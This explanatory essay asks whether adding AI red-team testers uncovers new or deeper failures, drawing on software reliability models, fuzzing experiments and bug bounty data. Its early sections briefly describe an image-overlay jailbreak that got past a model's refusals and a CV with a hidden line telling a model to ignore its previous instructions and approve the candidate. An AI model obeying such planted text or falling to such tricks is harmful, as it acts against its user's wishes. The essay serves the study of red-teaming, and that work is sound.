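# Do more testers find deeper AI failures, or only more shallow ones?

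## What counts as a failure, a new failure and a deep failure

Red-teaming is the practice of searching an AI system for inputs or situations in which it fails or does harm. The term comes from the military. The US armed forces had "red teams" stand in for the Soviet Union as early as the 1960s (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024), and computer security used the term before AI developers did. Today the target is usually a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces its own, or a product built around one.

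Whoever pays for testing has to decide how many testers to hire. Extra testers may find failures that others have already reported, more failures of a familiar kind, or kinds of failure that nobody had seen. Which of these they find depends on the testers and the system. It also depends, more than one might expect, on how the person paying defines a failure, a new failure and a deep failure.

Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, five at AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found three types of team. Expert teams consisted of a few selected testers with special skill, time or access to the system's internals. Crowds consisted of many testers admitted with little or no selection, who in these exercises came from crowdworking platforms or were attending a live event. The remaining teams relied on automated search, in which a program, often a language model, generates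 attempts and refines them. Developers also mix these methods, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's own manual, automated and combined campaigns.

Developers rely on red-teaming because fixed tests miss some failures. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, whereas a red team can tailor its inputs to the system it is testing and search for the worst behaviour, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out. But finding no failures does not show that the risk is low. The report notes that testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources, and that the results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

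Much of the work concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one found by Microsoft's red team. A model that accepted pictures usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over an image. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email, a web page or a file, to make it act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the model, hides a line in the CV telling it to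 ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

### Who decides that a system has failed

Neither definition specifies when an attempt (one try against one system) has succeeded. That depends on a policy, and policies differ. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw very broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of some explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and finds that the organisations behind them accept quite different things. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability reward programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reviews AI vendors' rules for bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of flaws, normally only the first person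 to report each one. It found seven vendors that exclude some attacks on the ground that the model is behaving as expected. The same transcript can therefore earn a reward from one company and be rejected by another.

Researchers usually summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that many published rates instead give the share of *goals* that testers met, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. They examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first method sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the best of them was judged harmful, while the second sampled only one. If a single response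 has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. A large part of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from the number of tries.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether each response counts as a success, also adds errors. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a fraction t of real successes and wrongly counts a fraction f of the other responses as successes, the measured rate will average tα + f(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "success" on one system and towards "failure" on the other.

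Even a perfectly measured attack success rate doesn't show how many different failures the testers found. A thousand successful attacks count the same toward the rate whether they all repeat one trick or each expose a different failure.

### Raymond's claim about many eyes

The best-known argument for adding testers comes from ordinary software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay first presented in 1997, the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote over the internet, worked so well. Linus Torvalds, who led the project, treated users as fellow developers and released new versions very often, in the early days sometimes more than once a day. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond states formally that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be "characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".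 His informal version, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", became famous.

In Raymond's argument, a bug is shallow relative to a person, so a shallow bug need not be trivial. Raymond grants that more testers may not make the deepest bug any less complex from its developer's point of view. But they raise the chance that someone's habits and tools happen to fit the bug, which makes it shallow to that person. The argument depends on the testers' variety as well as their number, because each new user strains the program in a slightly different way. A thousand testers who all think alike would not help much.

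Other features of Raymond's setting matter when people apply the slogan to AI. His volunteers could read the source code, and they had selected themselves by being interested enough to learn the program and attempt a repair. Raymond thought they seldom wasted effort on bugs that someone else had already fixed, because fixes went out so quickly. Torvalds added the correction that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

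In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the programmer Jeff Atwood distinguishes people who only use a program from people who study its code. He was writing about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used open-source code that went unnoticed for two years. By his distinction, most people in an AI red-teaming crowd are users, because they type something in and look at what comes out.

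### Rare, severe, general

If a shallow failure is one that is obvious to someone, a deep failure should be one that is obvious to nobody, or nearly nobody. But people who ask whether a search finds "deep" failures often have another meaning in mind. They may mean failures that ordinary search rarely finds, that have severe effects, or that occur across many tasks or models. A failure can easily have one of these properties without the others.

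A failure can be rare and still hardly matter. Suppose a chatbot answers one harmless question with a mild insult once in a thousand tries. A tester who asks the question 100 times has roughly a 10% chance of seeing the insult, while a program that asks it 5,000 times will almost certainly see it. Rarity therefore depends on both the failure and the search, much as Raymond's shallowness depends on who is looking.

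A severe failure, however, can be easy to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI product for processing video and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, with a well-known type of vulnerability. A malicious video file could have let an attacker reach internal resources and gain higher privileges. But a competent security tester would know to look for this vulnerability, and it affected one old component in one product.

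Prompt injection is the obvious example of generality. David C traces it to the fact that language models continue a text without enforcing any boundary between the instructions and the data in it. Any product that feeds outside material to such a model has this weakness. Yet the hidden line in the CV took little ingenuity, and its effect was an undeserved interview. In a system that can call other software, the same weakness lets an attacker do as much damage as they could with direct access to that software.

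More attempts most directly help testers find rare failures, since each attempt is another chance to hit one. Whether testers also find severe or general failures depends on where they look, and a large group won't necessarily look in the right places.

### The unit of counting

A "new" failure is harder to pin down than a deep one. Take an invented contest in which testers submit 1,000 successful prompts. Between them the prompts break 40 tasks, that is, 40 different things the models were supposed to refuse. On inspection they use only 12 techniques, such as role-play or writing the request in code, and the techniques all exploit 3 underlying causes. The organisers then run the contest again with twice as many testers. The outcome might look like this:

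| What the organisers count | Original contest | Twice the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tasks broken | 40 | 44 |
| Techniques | 12 | 13 |
| Underlying causes | 3 | 3 |

Whether extra testers find more failures depends on what you count. In a contest, adding testers can double the number of successful prompts without revealing any new causes of failure. If the number of attempts also doubles, the attack success rate stays the same.

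The right unit depends on the purpose. A company collecting examples to train a filter may find the second thousand prompts useful. For a company deciding what to repair, the natural unit is the failure class, a group of successful attempts that share a technique or cause, so that one remedy might stop them all. Units can also be too coarse. If the organisers file every success under "the model does not reliably tell instructions from data", no later search for that kind of failure can find anything new.

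Practitioners draw similar distinctions, but not identical ones. OpenAI separates issues (such as hate speech) from examples of an issue and from the attacks that elicit it. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the technique, the weakness it exploits and the resulting impact, and they add that a single operation may involve several of each. The invented contest is therefore simpler than real testing. Real findings do not fit neatly into a hierarchy from prompts to causes, and two careful people can sort the same findings into different numbers of classes.

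Conventional software has a milder form of the problem. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system that finds and patches vulnerabilities automatically and treats two findings as duplicates if their crashes leave the same signature. Because one vulnerability can produce different signatures, the system also shows the crash reports to three language models and merges the findings if at least two of the models classify them as redundant.

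### Why a model failure is not a software bug

Programmers can usually settle such disputes in conventional software by changing the faulty code. If two symptoms disappear together, they were probably one bug. In the FFmpeg case, the product's developers identified the fault, replaced the component with a secure version and isolated it from the network. Developers can seldom identify and replace the part of a language model that causes a failure.

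Models answer with some randomness. The same model, unchanged, may refuse a prompt once and fully comply the next time, so a failure is better described by a probability than by a yes or no. This makes it harder to measure what extra testers contribute. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes its output highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. A crowd can therefore break more tasks by repeating the same prompts, without anyone finding a new attack.

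Testers also can't trace an AI failure to a line of code. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a prompt works, testers have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and its details can depend on chance differences in that training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 models, from three separate training runs on each of 25 recipes for training data. They made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for 150 models in total. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and checked whether the same prompts broke different models.

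Two models from a single original run were almost perfectly correlated (0.984). The correlation fell to 0.811 for two models from separate runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on its sibling from another run in just 27% of pairs.

Jailbreaks still transferred between models. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a sibling from another training run, so strong attacks mostly stayed strong, though the finer pattern changed. The models were small, with a billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently. But success on one model, even across many tasks, is not enough to show that a failure is general, because it may partly reflect the luck of a single training run.

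The last difference is whether the flaw can be fully fixed. SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent it by writing queries so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, because a language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or limit what the system may do after reading it. These measures lower the risk but don't remove it. Blocking known phrases helps least, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. Bullwinkel and colleagues take a similar view of jailbreaks. They hold that safety training makes jailbreaks harder but not impossible, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks take more effort through repeated rounds of attack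 and repair.

Partial repair also makes it unclear what counts as a new failure. Say a developer trains a model to refuse a certain jailbreak, and a tester later gets through with a paraphrase. The developer can log a second failure or log the original one as still open. A discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failures found against attempts, time or testers, will keep climbing if the developer logs each such paraphrase as a new failure and stay flat otherwise.

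## Why each new failure costs more than the last

The simplest search to analyse repeats one kind of attempt against a system that never changes. Suppose each attempt is a fresh random draw with a chance p of hitting a particular failure. As with repeated tries at a single harmful request, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding this up over every failure in the system gives the expected number of distinct failures after n attempts:

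D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

where pᵢ is the chance that one attempt hits failure i. The sum is correct even if one attempt can hit several failures at once. Plotted against n, D(n) is the discovery curve for a single, unvarying method of search.

### Six failures with different odds

Suppose a system has six failures. One attempt in 10 hits the most common failure, one in 100 hits the next, and the odds keep falling tenfold to one in 1,000,000 for the rarest. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a system where each of the six failures has odds of one in 1,000.

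| Attempts | Failures found, unequal odds | Failures found, equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When this system's failures have unequal odds, each tenfold increase in attempts finds about one more failure, until only the rarest is left. After n attempts, testers have almost certainly found every failure much more common than one in n and missed every failure much rarer. Only failures with odds near one in n could go either way, and there is about one of these at a time. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 takes 9,000 more attempts and finds about one more failure, and finding the next takes another 90,000.

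Extra testers find few new failures on this curve. If ten testers have made 1,000 attempts between them, ten more doing the same work will find a third of a new failure on average, compared with about 1.4 in the system with equal odds.

The argument depends on the odds spreading over a wide range, and the tenfold spacing is only for convenience. If the odds halved from one failure to the next, each doubling of attempts would add about one failure. Real software can have such a spread. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) models faults whose failure rates shrink by a constant factor, a pattern that engineers had observed at Siemens and elsewhere.

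A failure that turns up late on this curve is deep only in the sense of being rare.

### Four models of reliability growth

Software engineers have fitted formulas to this slowdown since the 1970s. These formulas, called software reliability growth models, predict how failures become rarer as developers test and repair a program. Below, t is the total amount of testing, so doubling the number of identical testers doubles the t they reach in a given time.

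The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 is one of the oldest software reliability models. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), it assumes that a program starts with N bugs, that each is equally likely to cause a failure, and that programmers remove each bug as soon as it causes a failure, without adding new ones. If each bug causes failures at rate φ, the program's total failure rate after i − 1 repairs is φ(N − i + 1).

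Even here, each new bug takes more testing to find than the last. In a program with 100 bugs, finding the last one takes on average 100 times as much testing, once the other 99 are found, as finding the first, because testers have one bug left to hit instead of 100. But enough testing will find nearly all of them. If a given amount of testing finds half the bugs, twice as much would find three quarters, and ten times as much would find 99.9%.

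*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) lists a later version of the formula, by Shanthikumar, in which the failure rate is proportional to a power of the number of bugs left. If that power is 2, removing half the bugs cuts the failure rate to a quarter. This crudely models testing that removes the bugs that cause the most failures first.

The Goel–Okumoto model has the same curve as Jelinski–Moranda but treats *a*, the total number of failures testers will eventually find, as an average. The number found in any given week varies randomly around the curve. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) classes it as a "perfect debugging" model, in which programmers always correct each fault and never introduce another.

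John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto dropped the assumption that the total number of failures is finite. In their logarithmic model, each failure that testers find and programmers fix reduces the failure rate by a constant proportion. If the starting rate is λ₀, the rate after μ failures is λ₀e^(−θμ). Early fixes therefore lower the rate the most, and the number of failures found keeps rising slowly for as long as testing continues. With θ = 0.05, every doubling of a long testing campaign finds about 14 more failures, whether the doubling takes a week or a year.

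Bev Littlewood's model keeps the number of bugs finite but gives each bug its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, which allows for a few high rates and many low ones. A bug that has survived long testing probably has a low rate, so the model lowers the expected rate of every surviving bug as testing goes on. This adds to the drop in the program's overall failure rate from removing bugs.

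| Model | Expected failures found by t | Effect of doubling the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | N(1 − e^(−φt)) | Squares the unfound fraction: 20% becomes 4% |
| Goel–Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | The same |
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | Adds about (ln 2)/θ failures each time, once t is large |
| Littlewood | N[1 − (β/(β + t))^α] | Multiplies the unfound fraction by about 2^(−α) once t is large: with α = 0.5, 20% becomes 14% |

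These models predict very different benefits from hiring more testers. A second team will leave few bugs undiscovered if all bugs are about equally easy to find, but will find only a modest share of the remaining bugs if some are much harder to find than others.

One project's past failures are often not enough to determine which model is right. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, gives an example from an IBM failure history. A curve fitted to 14 days of data gets steadily steeper throughout. When the same curve is extended to 21 days, it starts to flatten at about day 14.6, just after the data end. The flattening comes from the formula and was never observed, so a fitted curve that levels off is weak evidence that the bugs are running out. Huynh also tested a statistical procedure for inferring the shape of the underlying process on 200 simulated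 histories of a difficult kind. It gave a definite number of bends for only 22 of them, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, shows that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about how programs behave, so no general method can list every vulnerability. Spring adds that a program connected to a network or a keyboard can receive input without end. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have found the last vulnerability, but it is little help in predicting how quickly a particular search will find the next one, since even an endless supply could yield only one find a decade.

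### Rare bugs at IBM and the 1/t rule

The classic evidence that some bugs cause problems far more often than others comes from a 1984 paper by Edward Adams of IBM, who studied the company's records of software problems. About a third of the faults were in his rarest class, where a single fault would cause a problem roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A few faults with high rates caused much of the trouble, and customers tended to hit those early in a product's life. Adams concluded that preventive fixes were worthwhile mainly for these few. Once a product had seen hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to wait for a problem and then fix it, partly because fixes introduced new errors.

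In Adams's records, the failure rate of a large system also fell roughly as k/t, for some constant k. This is much slower than an exponential decline, and the equal-bug models can't reproduce it.

A bug that makes a fraction λ of tests fail will survive t random tests with a probability of about e^(−λt), so it contributes about λe^(−λt) to the program's expected failure rate. This contribution is small for common bugs, which testers have probably removed already, and for very rare bugs, which seldom cause a failure. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals about 0.37/t. If the program started with N₀ bugs, its expected failure rate after t tests is therefore at most about 0.37N₀/t, whatever the mix of common and rare bugs.

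Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derive a bound of this form with methods from thermodynamics. They also argue that the failure rate of a large system stays close to k/t over a very long period, from when the tests far outnumber the original bugs until they approach the number of possible inputs. As testers remove one set of bugs, rarer ones become the main source of failures. The number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of t.

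The upper bound requires few assumptions beyond random tests and bugs being fixed promptly. For the rate to stay near k/t, each tenfold range in the odds of triggering a bug must also contain roughly as many bugs as the next. If all bugs were equally likely to be triggered, the program would improve much faster. Brady and colleagues report that Adams's figures fit this even spread for rare bugs, while more common bugs follow a steeper pattern.

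The six-failure example has this even spread, with one failure in each band. After 1,000 attempts, the next one has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of finding a new failure. After 10,000, the chance is 1 in 21,000.

The 1/t rule implies that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to reach an average of 10,000 hours between failures. Ten testers can do that testing in a tenth of the time, but they can't reduce the total hours. Focusing only on severe bugs doesn't help either, because, as Brady and colleagues point out, the equations apply equally to any one type of bug, such as those that could leak classified information, provided there are enough of them. The severe bugs then have their own 1/t curve, and each one takes more testing to find than the one before.

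Other exponents are possible. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, write the discovery rate after n attempts as C/n^α. If α is above 1, the total found approaches a ceiling. If α is 1 or less, the total grows without limit, logarithmically at 1 and faster below it. Drawing on earlier experiments, they put α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzing, in which a program alters inputs at random, and at about 0.4 for bug bounty participants taken together, who bring more varied approaches. At 0.4, doubling the attempts would find about 50% more vulnerabilities. The two exponents are only roughly comparable, because the experiments covered different software and counted different things (many of the fuzzers' crashes were not vulnerabilities).

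### Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments

A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and checks for crashes. It can repeat the same kind of search for days, which makes it good for measuring a discovery curve. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, gathered more than four CPU years of data on almost 300 open-source programs. Of these, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's platform for testing open-source software, and 25 came from a Google benchmark whose programs each contain at least one known vulnerability. The other six included the network analyser Wireshark and the video software FFmpeg.

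Böhme and Falk used two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, which keep any input that reaches new parts of the code and alter it to make more inputs. They counted vulnerabilities and crashed campaigns, and used four measures of how much of the code the fuzzer had reached.

Two laws summarise the results. Finding the *same* bugs faster takes proportionally more machines, so twice as many machines find all the known bugs in half the time. Finding *new* bugs in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines. A tester who wants one more bug within 24 hours might need to double the number of machines, then double it again for the next bug.

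Böhme and Falk estimated how quickly larger fleets of machines would find bugs without running the fuzzers on those fleets. They recorded when each discovery happened and divided that time by the number of machines. If one machine found a bug after six hours, they assumed eight machines would find it after 45 minutes. This treats eight machines as one machine running eight times as fast, as if they lost no time to coordination and shared every useful input instantly. They describe the analysis as optimistic for this reason.

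The method makes the law about known bugs true by construction. In the benchmark, one machine took an average of five hours and 40 minutes to expose a certain set of vulnerabilities. In the analysis, 512 machines do it in under a minute, but that figure is the single-machine time divided by 512, which is about 40 seconds whatever the software is like. The real evidence is the shape of the discovery curve for one campaign, which supports the law about new bugs.

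The evidence for a logarithmic relationship is fairly strong. When Böhme and Falk plotted the extra vulnerabilities found in the benchmark against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line explained 97% of the variation in eight-minute campaigns and 99% in one-minute campaigns. The one-minute campaigns used from one to 256 machines. Some of the other plots stop at eight machines, or three doublings, and many curves look straight over so short a range.

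AFL often did worse than the law predicts. On three of the six larger programs, the number of useful inputs did not rise steadily even when the number of machines grew exponentially. For Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. For the XML library libxml2, however, the amount of code reached jumped unexpectedly. Böhme and Falk kept that campaign going for three months, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes, and found two straight stretches with different slopes. Evidently, a search that has slowed can speed up again when the fuzzer reaches a new region of the program.

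Böhme and Falk's explanation uses the discovery formula from the start of this analysis. While the chance of finding a particular bug is small, doubling the machines nearly doubles that chance. Once the chance passes about 63%, further machines add less and less. A program with many bugs has many of these curves, each rising at a different point, and together they add up to roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line appeared in simulations with 1,000 bugs but not with a single bug. Böhme and Falk state that the law fails if all the bugs are equally likely to be found or if only one is left.

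### An objection from UltraFuzz

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, built a fuzzer that ran on many real processor cores at once. A central scheduler gave each core a different input and passed on new finds immediately. They report that n cores running for one hour beat one core running for n hours. They call this "super-linear acceleration" and suggest it might cast doubt on Böhme and Falk's law.

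*UltraFuzz* (2020), a later version of the paper, gives figures for 16 programs. With eight core-hours, the tool reached on average 0.99 times as many code branches as ordinary AFL on one core. With 128 core-hours, it reached 1.06 times as many. It also found 20 vulnerabilities to AFL's 10, though 12 of the 20 were in the plotting tool gnuplot.

The paper gives two main reasons for the gain. First, AFL spends extra effort on an input that has just led to a new path. If two cores reach the same new path from different inputs, both inputs get the extra effort, whereas a single core trying them in turn would give it only to the first. In one experiment, AFL covered about 4% fewer branches without this extra effort, so it explains at most part of the gain. Second, cores running in parallel are less likely to get stuck on one unpromising input, because a core that gets past it can share its progress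 with the others.

In these results, a real fleet did slightly better than Böhme and Falk assumed possible. They treated a perfectly coordinated fleet as equivalent to one fast machine, and thought real fleets could only do worse. Instant sharing seems to be essential, since *UltraFuzz* found no such gain with AFL's own parallel mode or with machines running separately. In Böhme and Falk's preliminary tests, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their finds did little better than 32 that learned nothing from their own, which also suggests that sharing matters.

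The objection is much weaker against the law about new bugs. Comparing two ways of using 128 core-hours doesn't show how much the last 64 added, but we can also work that out from the figures in *UltraFuzz*. For the font library freetype, 16 times the computing power reached 44% more branches, and for the text-matching library re2 it reached 2% more. Only gnuplot looks like a real exception. Successive doublings there added about 1,500, 3,400, 5,900 and 5,700 branches, which is far better than a steady amount per doubling. The experimenters chose large programs and short runs so that the fuzzers would still be in their most productive phase, and they don't expect the super-linear gain to last beyond it.

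### Which assumptions hold for AI systems

The discovery formula can apply to targets other than ordinary software. Whether it describes a search for failures in a language model depends on how the testers work and what the developer does while they search.

The formula treats attempts as independent draws. Sending a model the same prompt again gives a nearly independent draw of its answer, but doesn't test a new prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 triggers a certain failure every time it is sent. A thousand different prompts have a 63% chance of finding the failure, while a hundred prompts sent ten times each have a less than 10% chance. If every prompt triggers the failure once in 1,000 responses, both campaigns have a 63% chance. An organiser who knows only the total number of attempts can't tell which situation applies.

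Human testers also learn as they go, but this needn't break the logarithmic pattern. They reword a request that gets half an answer, and once a trick works, they try it on every other task. The fuzzers LibFuzzer and AFL also build on earlier attempts, and their discovery curves still flattened much as the formula for independent draws would predict.

The assumption of a fixed search method is less likely to hold. Each pᵢ depends on the method used, and if it is zero, no number of attempts with that method will find the failure. Microsoft's red team got past one model's refusals by overlaying instructions on an image, a weakness that no number of typed requests would have revealed. Smaller changes of method also matter. If a new technique raised the chance of finding the rarest of the six failures from one in 1,000,000 per attempt to one in 1,000, the probability of finding it within 1,000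 attempts would rise from 0.1% to 63%.

Security researchers made much the same point when Böhme and Falk asked them about the results. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the work by orders of magnitude. Lohn and Jackson's formula allows a rough comparison of speed with creativity. With α at 0.4, a search that makes attempts ten times as fast finds about four times as many vulnerabilities in the same period. A search with a lower α will eventually find vulnerabilities at a higher rate than the faster search, but this may happen too late for a developer who wants to find flaws before release.

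The growth models predict how often a program will fail after its developers have fixed what testers found, and they depend on those fixes being complete. In ordinary software, fixes were never quite complete. Brady and colleagues mention a correction, which they trace to Adams, in which each failure leads to the removal of only 0.85 of a bug on average. The shortfall is likely to be much larger for language models. Safety training might reduce the odds of a jailbreak from one in 100 attempts to one in 10,000, so testers would need about 100 times as many attempts to find it again.

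Repairing an AI model can also fix more than the growth models account for. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, each repair removes only the bug that just caused a failure, but a round of safety training may block many related attacks, including some that nobody has tried.

Finally, the target has to stay the same. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million short fuzzing sessions on 878 ordinary software projects in OSS-Fuzz while developers were still changing the code. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects. That share fell to 20% for the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then levelled off at a median of 2.19%, and was still around that level after 2,000 sessions. If it had kept falling as 1/t from 36%, it would have been about 0.04% by the thousandth session. New code is the most likely reason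 for the difference, since an earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite traced 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes.

A new version of a language model may change more than a typical software update does. In the experiment with 150 small models, the jailbreaks that worked best differed even between training runs on the same data. Retraining can make a one-in-a-million failure fairly common, and a common one rare. Policies change too, as Spring notes, so a behaviour can become a failure even if the system stays the same. If a developer keeps releasing new versions, the same testers using the same methods could keep finding a few new failures, long after they had found nearly all they could in the original model.

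## What happens when many people search the same software

A crowd should find more than one tester who makes the same number of attempts, mainly because different people bring different methods, and a new method can make a one-in-a-million failure easy to find. Brady and colleagues, who derived the 1/t rule, also suggested that each tester's choices of what to try put a program in a slightly different environment, which exposes bugs that others would miss.

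### One tester in 200

Suppose testers who search a program in the usual way find a certain flaw once in 1,000,000 attempts. One tester in 200 knows an old file format that the program still reads and finds the flaw once in 100 attempts, but nobody knows in advance which tester that is.

| Who searches | Total attempts | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One tester with the usual approach | 100,000 | 10% |
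| 10 testers picked at random, 100 attempts each | 1,000 | 3% |
| 10 testers picked at random, 10,000 attempts each | 100,000 | 14% |
| 1,000 testers picked at random, 100 attempts each | 100,000 | 96% |

If 1,000 people make 100 attempts each, five of them are suitable testers on average, and each suitable tester has a 63% chance of finding the flaw. Ten people who make 10,000 attempts each, for the same total, do little better than the usual approach alone, because there is only a 5% chance that any of them is suitable. If one is, most of that person's attempts are unnecessary.

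The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If only one tester in 20,000 knew the format, the crowd's chance of finding the flaw would fall from 96% to 12%, hardly better than the usual approach. If the usual approach hit the flaw once in 1,000 attempts, the crowd would find it about 100 times, and all but one of those reports would be duplicates.

Using testers with varied methods avoids the slowdown that comes from repeating one method, but discovery eventually slows in a similar way. If qᵢ is the chance that a newly recruited tester finds flaw i, then m testers will find Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^m] distinct flaws on average. This is the earlier discovery formula applied to people instead of attempts. Going from 1,000 testers to 2,000 raises the chance of finding the flaw in the example only from 96% to 99.9%. If other flaws would be found by one tester in 2,000, one in 20,000 and so on,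 each tenfold increase in testers finds roughly one more flaw. The slowdown comes sooner if the recruits all learned from the same guides, because the group then has far fewer methods than people.

The same reasoning applies to fuzzers. According to Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a team can run a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of iterations until it seems to have found everything, and the next day somebody finds many more good bugs with five lines of Python. The post concludes that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. It bases this on experience and reports no experiment comparing the two.

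### Hong and Page's theorem

People who argue for diverse teams often cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The solvers in their model look for the highest value among many points. Each has its own rule for moving to a better point and stops when the rule finds no improvement. In a group, the next solver starts where the previous one stopped. In Hong and Page's simulations, groups picked at random found slightly higher values on average than groups of the best individual solvers, which tended to use similar rules and stop at the same points.

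The theorem assumes that no solver always reaches the best point alone, but that at any other point, some solver in the pool can find a better one. Hong and Page draw so many solvers from the pool that the sample contains many copies of each type. The top group therefore consists of copies of the best solver, and it gets stuck wherever that solver does. A large enough random group contains every type, so some solver can always improve on the group's current point until the group reaches the best one.

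The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this is close to trivial, because the "high-ability" group is just copies of one solver and the assumptions guarantee that the random group succeeds. In software testing, the key assumption would be that for every flaw, somebody in the pool of testers can find it. Raymond claimed more or less the same thing, so the theorem can't be evidence for his claim. An organiser also can't use the theorem to work out how large the random group has to be, and in the example above ten testers were far too few.

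### Bounty hunters on HackerOne

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, which hosts such programmes for many organisations. They collected data on every reward, including its date, from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016.

Across the programmes, the number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10. By that formula, a programme with twice as many researchers has about 2.14 times as many bugs, so the number of bugs per researcher rises slightly as the crowd grows. In the median programme, however, discoveries declined with time since launch, roughly as t^(−0.4), so the weekly number drops by about a quarter each time a programme's age doubles.

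Individual researchers soon ran out of bugs they could find. The share of researchers who found more than x bugs in a given programme fell as x^(−1.63), so only about 32% of those who passed any given number also passed twice that number. Maillart and colleagues write that the most anyone found in one programme was about 40, but a figure caption in their paper gives 400. Rewards rose for later bugs, but not fast enough to offset the falling odds of finding one, so a researcher could expect to earn more by moving to another programme, and many did. Maillart and colleagues conclude that programmes should focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well.

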